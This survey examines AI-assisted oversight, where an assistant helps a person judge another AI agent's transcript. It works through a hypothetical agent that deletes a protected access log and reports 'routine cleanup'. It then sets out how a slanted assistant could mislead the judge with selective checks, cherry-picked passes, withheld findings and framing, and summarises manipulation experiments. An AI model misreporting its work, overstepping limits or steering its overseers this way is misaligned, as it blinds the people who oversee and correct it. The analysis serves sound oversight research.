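# Manipulation and overreliance when people judge AI behavior with the help of an AI assistant

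## What does it mean to judge acceptability through an AI assistant?

AI-assisted oversight is the use of one AI system to help a person evaluate the behavior of another. Developers use it when that behavior is too long or too technical for a person to check alone. For example, an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files, can leave a record of hundreds of actions. The person who decides whether those actions were acceptable is the *judge*, the AI system that helps is the *assistant*, and the decision, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", is the *verdict*. The assistant may steer the judge toward a wrong verdict, or the judge may rely on the assistant instead of evaluating the actions.

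Suppose a company has a coding agent move its billing service to a new server, an overnight job of 340 steps. At step 40, the agent opens a note from the system administrator saying that one log file is the only record of who looked at customer accounts, and that the company must keep it for a year. At step 212, the disk is nearly full, and the agent deletes that file. The move succeeds, every test passes, and the agent mentions "routine cleanup" in its closing message. The deletion was unacceptable, but to see this a judge has to connect it to the note the agent opened 172 steps earlier.

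### Why training needs a verdict

Developers want the verdict because they train on it. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for situations in which a model behaves badly, and the developers then train the model until it stops behaving badly in them. Paul Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, gave an early description of the loop for AI agents:

1. The adversary sets up a situation and the agent acts in it. The result is a transcript, the full record of what the agent observed and did.
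2. An oracle, for instance a quality analyst, decides whether the transcript is catastrophic.
3. If it is, the transcript goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1, the adversary gets +1 for having found it, and the search starts again.
4. If it is not, the adversary gets −1 and tries another situation. After enough failures in a row, the agent moves on to real work.

The oracle is used only during training. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time to consult the oracle, so whatever it missed remains in the model.

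Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) uses the wider notion of acceptability, taken from Christiano, which has to meet two conditions. First, people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behavior should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does failing to do anything interesting. The verdict in the log file case therefore depends on what the agent had already read. If it had never opened the administrator's note, the same deletion with the same damage might have passed as an honest mistake.

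Hubinger's scheme is "relaxed" because the adversary only has to describe a bad situation, without constructing it. The search can then include future events that nobody can stage in training, but the overseer must estimate how the model would behave in a situation that has never occurred.

Neither version of the loop corrects a mistaken verdict. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explicitly assumes a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, likewise assume that someone has already identified the bad behavior. When someone has, the training step can work very well. They taught a 20-billion-parameter model to follow planted hints toward wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, then trained the habit away. Among questions the model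 could otherwise answer, the share where a hint switched its answer to the planted one fell from 70.3% to 2.0%. But they could identify the bad behavior with an answer key, and no such key exists for judging the deleted log.

### Why the judge needs help

A person who read the migration transcript without an AI assistant could easily judge it acceptable. Christiano anticipated this problem. He argued that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human, so the judge should be a "human+AI team" more competent than the system in training.

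*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of the difficulty. In the study, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, often with high confidence. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, or misread the evidence of it when they had it. The log deletion is also a silent fault, since every test passes. Human review is common in deployed systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation.

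Researchers call attempts to close this gap *scalable oversight* or, at Google DeepMind, *amplified oversight*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) aims for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. Its example is a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, however, a person can quickly decide whether the flaw is real. This approach relies on flaws being easier to check than to find. Some schemes go further and have AI advocates argue before the judge. In debate, each side has an advocate, while in consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer.

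Simpler help comes in several forms, which leave the judge different amounts of work. A *summary* of the migration might read "The agent moved the service, freed disk space and ran the tests." *Retrieved evidence* would be the administrator's note and the delete command, shown side by side without comment. A *critique* identifies a fault, in this case that step 212 deleted the file that the note at step 40 protects. A *recommendation* is a ready-made verdict, perhaps with a confidence figure ("acceptable, 85%"). An *argument* is a case for one verdict, for instance that a full disk would have crashed the billing service and cost the company more than losing an old log. Real assistants mix these forms. To study the parts of such a mixture separately, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, showed different groups of people different pieces of one fact-checking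 assistant's output.

This kind of help does not always lead to better verdicts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read an agent's steps with summaries in between still missed small but important errors. A redesigned display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

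The assistant also makes its own mistakes. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test from 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something. An AI monitor sees each session only up to the objection and has to find the decision the user ought to have checked. One of their examples, a session cleanup that risks deleting data the user wanted to keep, is similar to the log file case. Eight recent models scored between 0.26 and 0.61 across the measures, where 1 is perfect. A judge who works with such an assistant will regularly receive reports that leave out the decision that mattered.

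### Persuasion, manipulation and overreliance

Suppose the judge leans toward "acceptable" but changes the verdict after the assistant puts the note and the delete command side by side. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, would call this *rational persuasion*. It works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. So an assistant can change a judge's mind without doing anything wrong, and this is often why the judge wanted an assistant.

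*Manipulation*, in the same paper, is influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. If the assistant writes that the agent "removed a duplicate log", the judge may reason correctly from that description and still reach the wrong verdict. "Deliberately" is hard to apply to software because people disagree about when an AI system can be said to intend anything. For the judge's purposes, it is enough to ask whether something, such as an instruction, a reward during training, or a goal the system has acquired, has pushed the assistant's output toward one verdict. If nothing has, a false report is an error rather than manipulation.

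*Overreliance* can occur even when no one is pushing for a particular verdict. Suppose an honest assistant misses the note at step 40, recommends "acceptable", and adds that it may have overlooked something. A judge working alone would have searched the transcript for the log's name and found the note, but this judge sees the recommendation and moves on. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to treat a machine's output as correct and neglect the evidence against it.

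In both versions the judge passes the transcript and the training loop receives the same label. The versions differ in how the judge reached the verdict, which the label doesn't show. Akbulut and colleagues separate *process harm*, which manipulation causes even when the target sees through it, from *outcome harm*, which occurs only if the person's beliefs or actions change for the worse. Overreliance shows up only in outcomes, and a count of wrong verdicts that followed the assistant's advice will also include successful manipulations. The distinction between manipulation and overreliance matters mostly for choosing a fix. Training the assistant to be honest would not have helped the second judge, whose assistant was already honest.

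### Following and overriding

When the assistant recommends a verdict, the judge can follow it or override it, and the assistant can be right or wrong.

| | Judge follows | Judge overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant right** | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict (*underreliance*) |
| **Assistant wrong** | Wrong verdict (*overreliance*, if the judge would more often have got such cases right alone) | Correct verdict |

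The condition in the lower left cell matters because some cases are hard, and a judge who gets one wrong with a mistaken assistant might have got it wrong anyway. A fair measurement therefore needs the *unaided verdict*, the one that the same judge or a comparable one gives without the assistant. Jain and colleagues measured this for people who checked the accuracy of sentences that an AI had written. On difficult sentences that the assistant got wrong, people who never saw its output were right only 61.5% of the time, so only errors beyond that 38.5% error rate count as overreliance. Their definition of underreliance has no baseline and counts every error on a sentence that the assistant got right.

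They also point out a weakness in how they sorted the sentences. They went by whether the assistant's final judgment was right, but an assistant can collect sound evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. An assistant that quoted the administrator's note in full but recommended "acceptable" would fall in the bottom row of the table, although it had given the judge everything needed to override that recommendation.

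A more serious difficulty is that only someone who knows the right answer can fill in the table. Experimenters usually get around this by choosing tasks that have a right answer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial verification tasks, with proxy measures. Judging whether a sentence is accurate is narrower than judging whether an agent's conduct was acceptable, which can depend on what the owner would have wanted and how much damage is tolerable. Most of the assistants in these experiments were also fallible and had no aim of their own. The results therefore apply more to the honest assistant that missed the note than to one that set out to hide it.

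### What a wrong verdict does to the trained model

A *false acceptance* is a verdict of "acceptable" on unacceptable behavior, and a *false rejection* is the opposite mistake. In Christiano's loop, a false acceptance means that the agent gets no penalty for deleting the log. It also gives the adversary −1 for finding a real failure, which trains it to search elsewhere.

It can be worse when the verdict itself serves as the reward. In their second experiment He and colleagues worked with a model whose bad behavior had no single trigger and no answer key, and they used an AI judge's score, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, as the reward. Their training method compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt has an *advantage*,

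advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Apply this to four attempts at the migration, two of which delete the log. With correct verdicts the deletions score −1 and the other two +1, the average is 0, and training pushes against deletion. If the judge passes all four, every attempt sits exactly at the average and the deletion draws no correction. Now let the judge catch one deletion, miss the other because its closing message called it routine cleanup, and wrongly reject one of the harmless attempts. The missed deletion has an advantage of +1 and the harmless attempt −1. Training now favors deleting the log under an innocent description. Shah and colleagues warn of this effect when they caution that training against a monitor could lead a system to hide bad behavior instead of dropping it.

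False rejections also do harm. An agent that loses reward for clearing temporary files it had permission to clear may learn to let disks fill up or to stop and ask about every file. That violates Hubinger's second condition, that acceptability should not make the task much harder. The adversary also earns +1 for each harmless transcript the judge rejects, so it will supply more of them.

The harm that wrong verdicts do in practice is less certain than the arithmetic implies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model solved problems, a second criticized the solutions, and a weak AI model acted as judge. When the researchers prompted the critic to be misaligned, it invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and the judge believed it. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. But those problems had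 correct answers, and a solver that keeps reaching them has a guide that an agent weighing up a log file lacks.

A false acceptance can be worse than a false rejection. Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event that people are unwilling to let happen even once, so for behavior that bad, a single false acceptance may be too many. Hubinger similarly proposes that the overseer need not be confident that a model is unacceptable, as long as the model cannot make the overseer confident that it is acceptable. A judge who followed this rule would withhold acceptance when in doubt. They would hold back the migration transcript until someone had accounted for the log, but they would also reject a fair number of harmless transcripts.

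## How could an assistant steer a judge without saying anything false?

A judge who withholds acceptance when in doubt still relies on the assistant to reveal many of the reasons for doubt. If the assistant reports only the reassuring parts of a transcript, the judge may never have doubts, even though every sentence of the report is true. The assistant can steer the judge by choosing which findings to report, which checks to run, or how to word a complete report. Economists worked out the logic of selective reporting decades ago in work on salesmen and prosecutors, and most of it applies to verdicts on AI behavior. We call an assistant *slanted* if something has pushed its output toward the verdict "acceptable".

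### Three passes out of ten

Suppose an assistant runs ten checks on an agent's transcript, such as whether the agent stayed within its permissions and whether it kept the files it had to keep. Acceptable behavior passes each check with probability 0.9 and unacceptable behavior with probability 0.5, and the checks are independent. Before seeing any results, the judge thinks the behavior is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. The assistant then reports three passes and does not mention the other seven checks.

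If the judge thinks that only three checks took place, Bayes' rule gives

confidence in "acceptable" = 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.729 / 0.854 ≈ 85%.

Now suppose the judge knows that the assistant ran ten checks and picked three passes to show. The judge then learns only that at least three of the ten checks passed. Acceptable behavior almost always passes at least three, and unacceptable behavior does so 94.5% of the time. The judge's confidence that the behavior is acceptable should therefore be 1 / (1 + 0.945), or about 51%, up from 50% before seeing the report.

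A judge who knows that the assistant shows every pass it finds can instead conclude from the same report that the other seven checks failed.

| What the judge knows about the three passes | Chance of this if acceptable | Chance of this if unacceptable | Confidence in "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only three checks took place | 72.9% | 12.5% | 85% |
| The assistant picked three passes from ten checks | over 99.99% | 94.5% | 51% |
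| Ten checks took place and only three passed | 0.0009% | 11.7% | under 0.01% |

A judge who saw all ten results and accepted the behavior whenever it was more likely acceptable than not would require at least eight passes, which unacceptable behavior gets only 5.5% of the time. A judge who saw three selected passes and didn't account for the selection would accept unacceptable behavior whenever the assistant could find three passes to show, which is 94.5% of the time. The judge can't tell which row of the table applies without knowing how the assistant chose the three passes.

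### Choosing what to check

An assistant that must report every result can still steer a judge if it also decides what to investigate, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. By law, he must report the full outcome of his investigation, but he chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The courtroom judge knows how he designed the investigation and why. Even so, he can win a conviction in 60% of cases when only 30% of defendants are guilty.

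The same numbers apply to verdicts on AI behavior. Of 100 transcripts, 30 are acceptable, and the judge accepts a transcript if it has at least a 50% chance of being acceptable. With no further information, the judge rejects all 100. A slanted assistant then designs a test that clears all 30 acceptable transcripts and 30 of the 70 unacceptable ones. Each cleared transcript has exactly a 50% chance of being acceptable, so the judge accepts all 60, half of them wrongly.

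The judge has reasoned correctly and heard nothing false, but the help has not improved accuracy, which stays at 70%. Working alone, the judge would have wrongly rejected 30 transcripts. With the test, the judge wrongly accepts 30 instead, and false acceptances teach an agent to repeat bad behavior.

This works because Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's confidence after the test average out to the confidence before it, and here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The assistant gains nothing by raising confidence above 0.5, because the judge already accepts at 0.5. It also loses nothing if confidence drops from 0.3 to 0 in a transcript the judge would have rejected anyway. The best test for the assistant therefore lowers confidence in the rejected transcripts to 0, which allows it to raise confidence in the others to exactly 0.5.

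In practice, this steering might look innocent. For the billing migration, the assistant could check whether the service responds, whether account balances match and whether the test suite passes. A migration that corrupted customer records would fail, but one that deleted the access log would pass every check, just as a clean migration would. The assistant can report every result accurately and still steer the judge, because it left out a check for deleted files.

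The judge's standard also affects how accurate the assistant's test has to be. If the judge accepts only at 90% confidence, the assistant's best test passes all the acceptable transcripts and just one in 21 of the unacceptable ones. The judge then accepts about 33 of the 100 transcripts, about three of them wrongly, down from 30 wrongly accepted before. Strictness seems to have almost no downside in this model, since no acceptable transcript is rejected, but only because the assistant knows the standard in advance and can run such an accurate test. If no such test existed, the same judge might reject everything.

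By contrast, an assistant slanted toward acceptance doesn't need to persuade a lenient judge whose agents usually behave well. If 80% of transcripts are acceptable and the judge accepts any transcript that is at least 50% likely to be acceptable, the judge will accept by default. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender (here, the assistant) gains from designing a test only if the receiver (the judge) would not already do what the sender wants. The assistant does best by running checks that no transcript can fail, so that the judge keeps accepting.

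Their model assumes that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known, and that the receiver knows exactly how the test works. These assumptions often fail with real assistants. A judge who reads an assistant's report rarely knows how often each check clears bad behavior. An assistant that chooses both which checks to run and which results to report can combine this method with the cherry-picking described above.

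### What silence tells the judge

A judge who is suspicious of what the assistant provides can do better than one who only reacts to it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may be vague on the label but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A box with no label is probably empty. When buyers reason this way, the seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well print the true number.

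Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase. Economists call this *unraveling*. The seller with the best facts reveals them, then the next best seller has to do the same to avoid being taken for someone worse, and so on down.

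A judge can apply this by counting every unreported check as a failure. An assistant that shows three passes then gets the verdict in the bottom row of the table, and an assistant with nine passes has good reason to show all nine. For the migration, the judge might ask whether the agent deleted anything that someone had told it to keep. If the report doesn't include the answer, the judge assumes the agent did. This works even if the judge can't inspect the assistant, as long as the judge is willing to reject when the answer is missing.

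### When skepticism is not enough

The argument assumes that the judge knows what the assistant has found. Milgrom noted that, in effect, his buyer can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to reveal. According to Gao's (2022) summary in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, one answer is that outsiders do not know whether the manager has any evidence. A manager with bad evidence can therefore stay silent and pass for one who has none.

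Suppose 80 of 100 transcripts are acceptable, and the assistant finds decisive evidence about half of the acceptable ones and half of the unacceptable ones. It gives the judge proof that 40 transcripts are acceptable but withholds the faults it found in 10 others. The judge therefore hears nothing about 60 transcripts: those 10, plus 40 acceptable and 10 unacceptable ones on which the assistant found no decisive evidence. To the judge, each of these 60 has a 67% chance of being acceptable. A judge who accepts any transcript that is at least 50% likely to be acceptable will accept all 60, including the 10 the assistant knew were faulty.

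If the assistant found decisive evidence 90% of the time, only 8 of the 28 transcripts on which it stayed silent would be acceptable, and the judge would reject all 28. In this example, the judge's decision changes at 75%. The judge therefore benefits from knowing how thoroughly the assistant searched, for instance from a record of which steps it opened. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes the same tendency in Dye's model, where a sender who is more likely to have evidence conceals less of it. In the paper's own model, however, people pass information on to successors who are uncertain what their predecessors knew, and easier communication makes the senders more selective. In the limit, they conceal everything except the most favorable signal.

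Long transcripts make it easier for an assistant to hide evidence. Gao points out that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. A judge can click on a quoted step in a 340-step transcript and confirm that it happened, but would have to read the other 339 to know that nothing important was left out. In Gao's model, a sender with a lot of unfavorable data drops observations until the rest resembles the complete data of someone with less data and a better case. The result can include a few bad observations, as an honest report would, so a judge who looks only for suspiciously perfect reports may miss the omissions. The receiver therefore also discounts reports from honest senders who have little data.

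Grossman's seller gets a slightly higher price for each additional apple, which keeps the unraveling going, but a judge who can only accept or reject gives no such reward. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) includes a sales example that is easy to adapt. Suppose each agent's conduct is scored from 0 to 1, with all scores equally common, and the judge accepts when the expected score is at least 3/4. Whenever the score is at least 1/2, the assistant says so and gives no more detail. The average score in that range is exactly 3/4, so the judge accepts, even though half of those transcripts score below the standard. An assistant with a transcript that scores 0.95 could prove it, but has no reason to because the judge already accepts.

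Shishkin and colleagues find that full disclosure remains possible in such cases. A judge who took "at least 1/2" to mean exactly 1/2 would reject, so the assistant would have to be more precise. But a rational judge need not be this suspicious, and either pattern is stable once both sides expect it. Shishkin and colleagues also cite a result by Titova and Zhang that, with only two possible actions, selective disclosure can benefit the sender as much as a test designed in advance. If the judge gave a graded score, as the AI judge did in He and colleagues' second experiment, the assistant would regain some of its incentive to disclose, because better evidence would earn a better score.

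A judge can also read only so much. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the *k* most favorable. A judge who asks for a summary is in nearly the same position. If the summary has room for three checks, a slanted assistant will show three passes, and the right confidence is 51%. The judge would be wrong to count the other seven as failures, because perfect behavior would have produced the same summary. Grossman likewise limits his result to facts that are easy to communicate and verify. A patient would need years of medical training before a doctor could explain a contribution to ulcer research, and a judge reading a technical transcript can be in the same position.

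Finally, people may not be skeptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory with a simple laboratory game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. They decided how much to withhold based on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. This is discouraging for oversight, where feedback is scarce. A judge who accepted the migration would learn of the missing log only if someone later looked for it.

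A judge can also be too suspicious of omissions. The theory is about senders who know the facts and choose what to reveal, but an ordinary assistant often leaves things out because it did not notice them, as the AI monitors in Sun and colleagues' test did. A judge who treated every omission as proof of misconduct would reject many harmless transcripts, and an honest assistant could not prevent this by trying to disclose more.

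### Framing the same facts

A judge given selective evidence can ask what is missing, but *framing* can steer a judge even when nothing is missing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when a question is reworded but the options stay the same, which an ideal Bayesian judge would not do. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) studies framing in text written by large language models, the kind of AI system behind most assistants. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition of framing from Tversky and Kahneman.

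The simplest way for an assistant to frame the migration is through its choice of label. The deleted file was a log, so "removed a log file to free disk space" is true. It was also the only record of who had looked at customer accounts, so "destroyed the access record" is true as well. The two descriptions suggest different verdicts before the judge has considered any details.

An assistant can also steer a judge through its choice of comparison. This agent seems prudent next to one that let the disk fill up and crashed the billing service, but careless next to one that compressed some old files and kept the log. The order of the facts can also steer the judge. If the report opens with the administrator's note, the deletion reads as a violation, but if it opens with the disk nearly full, the deletion reads as a solution and the note as a complication.

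An assistant can also emphasize what the agent was trying to do ("it kept the overnight job from failing") or what resulted ("the company can no longer tell who viewed the accounts"). This kind of framing is hard to police because the verdict depends partly on intent. Honest mistakes are acceptable in Hubinger's sense, so a judge needs to know what the agent had read and what it was attempting. Every report has to start somewhere and emphasize something. A frame becomes a problem when it consistently favors one verdict, or when the judge would change the verdict on seeing the same facts described another way. A judge could test for the second problem by asking for both descriptions.

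### How often AI summaries change the framing

Language models often change the framing of a text when they summarize it, even when nobody tells them to. Alessa and colleagues had models summarize news interviews and Amazon product reviews, then used another model to classify each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models tested. In 10.12% of cases, the summary drew too heavily on the beginning of the text. A judge who relies on a summary like that could miss an agent's worst decision if it comes late in a long transcript.

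Individual models varied widely around the average. In the earlier version, Alessa and colleagues reported that three of four models changed the framing of 14.5% to 16% of the Amazon reviews, while the fourth, Phi-3-mini, changed 34.5%. Most of the changes were mild, and the most common one for product reviews was from positive to neutral. Complete reversals were rare. At most 2.2% of any model's summaries changed a text from negative to positive, and at most 1.8% changed one from positive to negative. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the largest open one in the final study had 27 billion parameters. Current assistants may do better, but we can't tell from this study.

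*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems. The paper counted a summary as framed if it offered an identifiable interpretation of the event through loaded words, blame, or selective emphasis. In one example, the human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while the machine summary described a "growing scandal". Both summaries can fit the same facts, so a check for factual errors would pass both.

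Pastorino and Moosavi estimate that people also frame what they summarize, in about 53% of summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science. Smaller models often fell below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey an interpretation. Models framed less after additional training on this style of summary, which suggests that developers could reduce framing if they measured it.

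These rates are based on labels from three language models that voted on each summary, and the researchers corrected the totals using 320 summaries that experts had labeled. When the models labeled a summary as framed, the experts agreed 77.8% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare groups of systems, but it would be a weak basis for telling a judge that one report is slanted.

For a slanted assistant, it matters more whether the changes lean one way. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) found that they did on the travel site TripAdvisor, where AI summaries were more positive than the customer reviews they summarized. Holtz, discussing the work, gives the sample as 905 hotels and asks whether the result would hold with other measures of sentiment. Alessa and colleagues more often saw positive reviews turn neutral, so the direction probably depends on the task and the system.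 The hotel summaries combine many customers' opinions, while the models Alessa and colleagues studied summarized one review at a time.

### Whether readers follow the frame

An AI summary can change readers' choices by changing how the original is framed. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. But the researchers deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive. Such reversals were rare in their data, so the difference of 32 percentage points does not show the effect of a typical summary. A summary that reverses a review arguably also misreports it, so not all of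 the effect comes from framing.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, separated the effect of order from the effect of content. Their 278 participants rated four products on five-point scales after reading the seller's description, then again after reading an AI summary and after reading a set of customer reviews. Half saw the summary before the reviews, and half saw the reviews first. The researchers edited Amazon's own summary of each product by hand, reversing its judgments one by one to make positive and negative versions.

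On average, a positive or negative summary moved people's attitude to the product 0.64 points in the same direction. The effect was larger when people read the summary before the reviews. In the fitted model, a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points if it came before the reviews and 0.6 points if it came after, while a positive summary raised them by about 0.3 and 0.2 points. Positive summaries may have had less effect partly because everyone had already read the seller's description, which left less room for attitudes to rise. Customer reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second, and they could overturn a first impression created by the summary. The summary was much less able to overturn one created by the reviews.

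This suggests that the note and the delete command in the migration transcript will probably carry more weight if the judge reads them before the assistant's account of them. The evidence is indirect, because the participants were shoppers considering a hypothetical purchase, with little at stake and no duty to investigate. A judge may well read more carefully. But the participants had only a few short texts and could read them all, which a judge cannot easily do with 340 steps.

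Participants also consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may underestimate how much the summaries affect them. If judges are like these participants, asking them whether the assistant influenced their verdict would not reliably show whether it did. A company would have to compare their verdicts with those of judges who had read a different summary or none.

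## How strongly have AI systems moved people's decisions in experiments?

The shoppers in Wang and colleagues' study read a fixed summary. A conversational assistant can also answer objections as they come up. In large experiments, conversations with AI systems have changed people's political opinions, investments, purchases and quiz answers. None of the participants were judging AI behavior, so applying the results to people who are requires some interpretation.

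### Conversation compared with one-sided cards

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants first marked on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they supported a policy, how they would divide a sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented supplements they preferred. About a third then turned over static cards that favored one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. Afterwards everyone marked their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or investing a small bonus.

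The secret instructions came in two versions. Under *explicit steering*, the model had to use specific manipulative tactics. Under *non-explicit steering*, the researchers gave it a hidden goal but no list of tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

The table below uses the paper's counts. People "switched" if they started on the side opposite the favored one and crossed the midpoint. Their view "hardened" if they started neutral or on the favored side and moved at least halfway from there to the end of the scale.

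| | One-sided cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| **Policy:** hardened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| **Finance:** switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| **Finance:** hardened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| **Health:** switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| **Health:** hardened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The model had its largest effect in finance, perhaps because a conversation let people explore technical details that weren't on the cards. About 60% of those who talked to it invested some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who saw the cards. On policy, about 40% of those who talked to the model signed a petition that matched its aim, compared with 34% of those who saw the cards, but donations did not differ significantly.

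In health, by contrast, the cards hardened people's views more often than the model did under non-explicit steering. With the model, 300 people's views hardened and 300 people's did not, for odds of 1 to 1. With the cards, the split was 315 to 231, for odds of 1.36 to 1. The odds ratio is 0.73, where a ratio below 1 means that the cards worked better. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards on policy or finance. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of its safety guardrails.

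The cards were slanted too, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to them. No group decided without help, so the total effect of one-sided help could be larger than these comparisons suggest. Results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, distinguishes a model's *propensity*, how often it tries manipulative tactics, from its *efficacy*, whether it changes minds. To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues in the conversations about public policy:

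- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate a danger or invent one
- "othering and maligning", which means running down an out-group or blaming it unfairly
- doubt about the person's environment, such as the people around them or the news
- doubt about the person's own perception, memory or abilities
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies under explicit steering. Under non-explicit steering, when it had only a goal and an instruction not to deceive, it did so in 8.8%. Despite this gap, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions.

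One reason may be that different cues were linked to opposite outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their environment. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to fear because someone is already resisting. The cue counts are also rough, because they came from an AI classifier that was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time on a set made up largely of difficult cases.

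For oversight, the bigger gap is that the list omits selective evidence. A company that screened only for manipulative language would miss an assistant that ran ten checks and reported only the three that passed. The company would also need to measure whether the assistant changes people's verdicts.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that psychological tactics added little. In its randomized trial, 233 people discussed hypothetical purchases or emotional problems with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist. In one version, GPT-4o tried to help. In another, it had a hidden aim of promoting a particular harmful option, and in the third it had the same aim plus a catalog of manipulation strategies.

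| Share of cases in which people moved to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial scenarios | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional scenarios | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives different financial figures: 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim.)

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But in addition to its objective, even the agent without the catalog was offered 100 points for the target option and 50 for any other harmful one, given a description of the participant's personality, and told to consider that person's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The trial also had only about 40 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate added effect from the tactics.

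### Whether people notice

Most participants in that trial did not seem to notice that the agent was working against them. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those whose agent had only a hidden aim found it helpful. Without being asked, 13.2% of this group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose agent also had the catalog of tactics. The tactics may have made the agent easier to spot without making it more effective.

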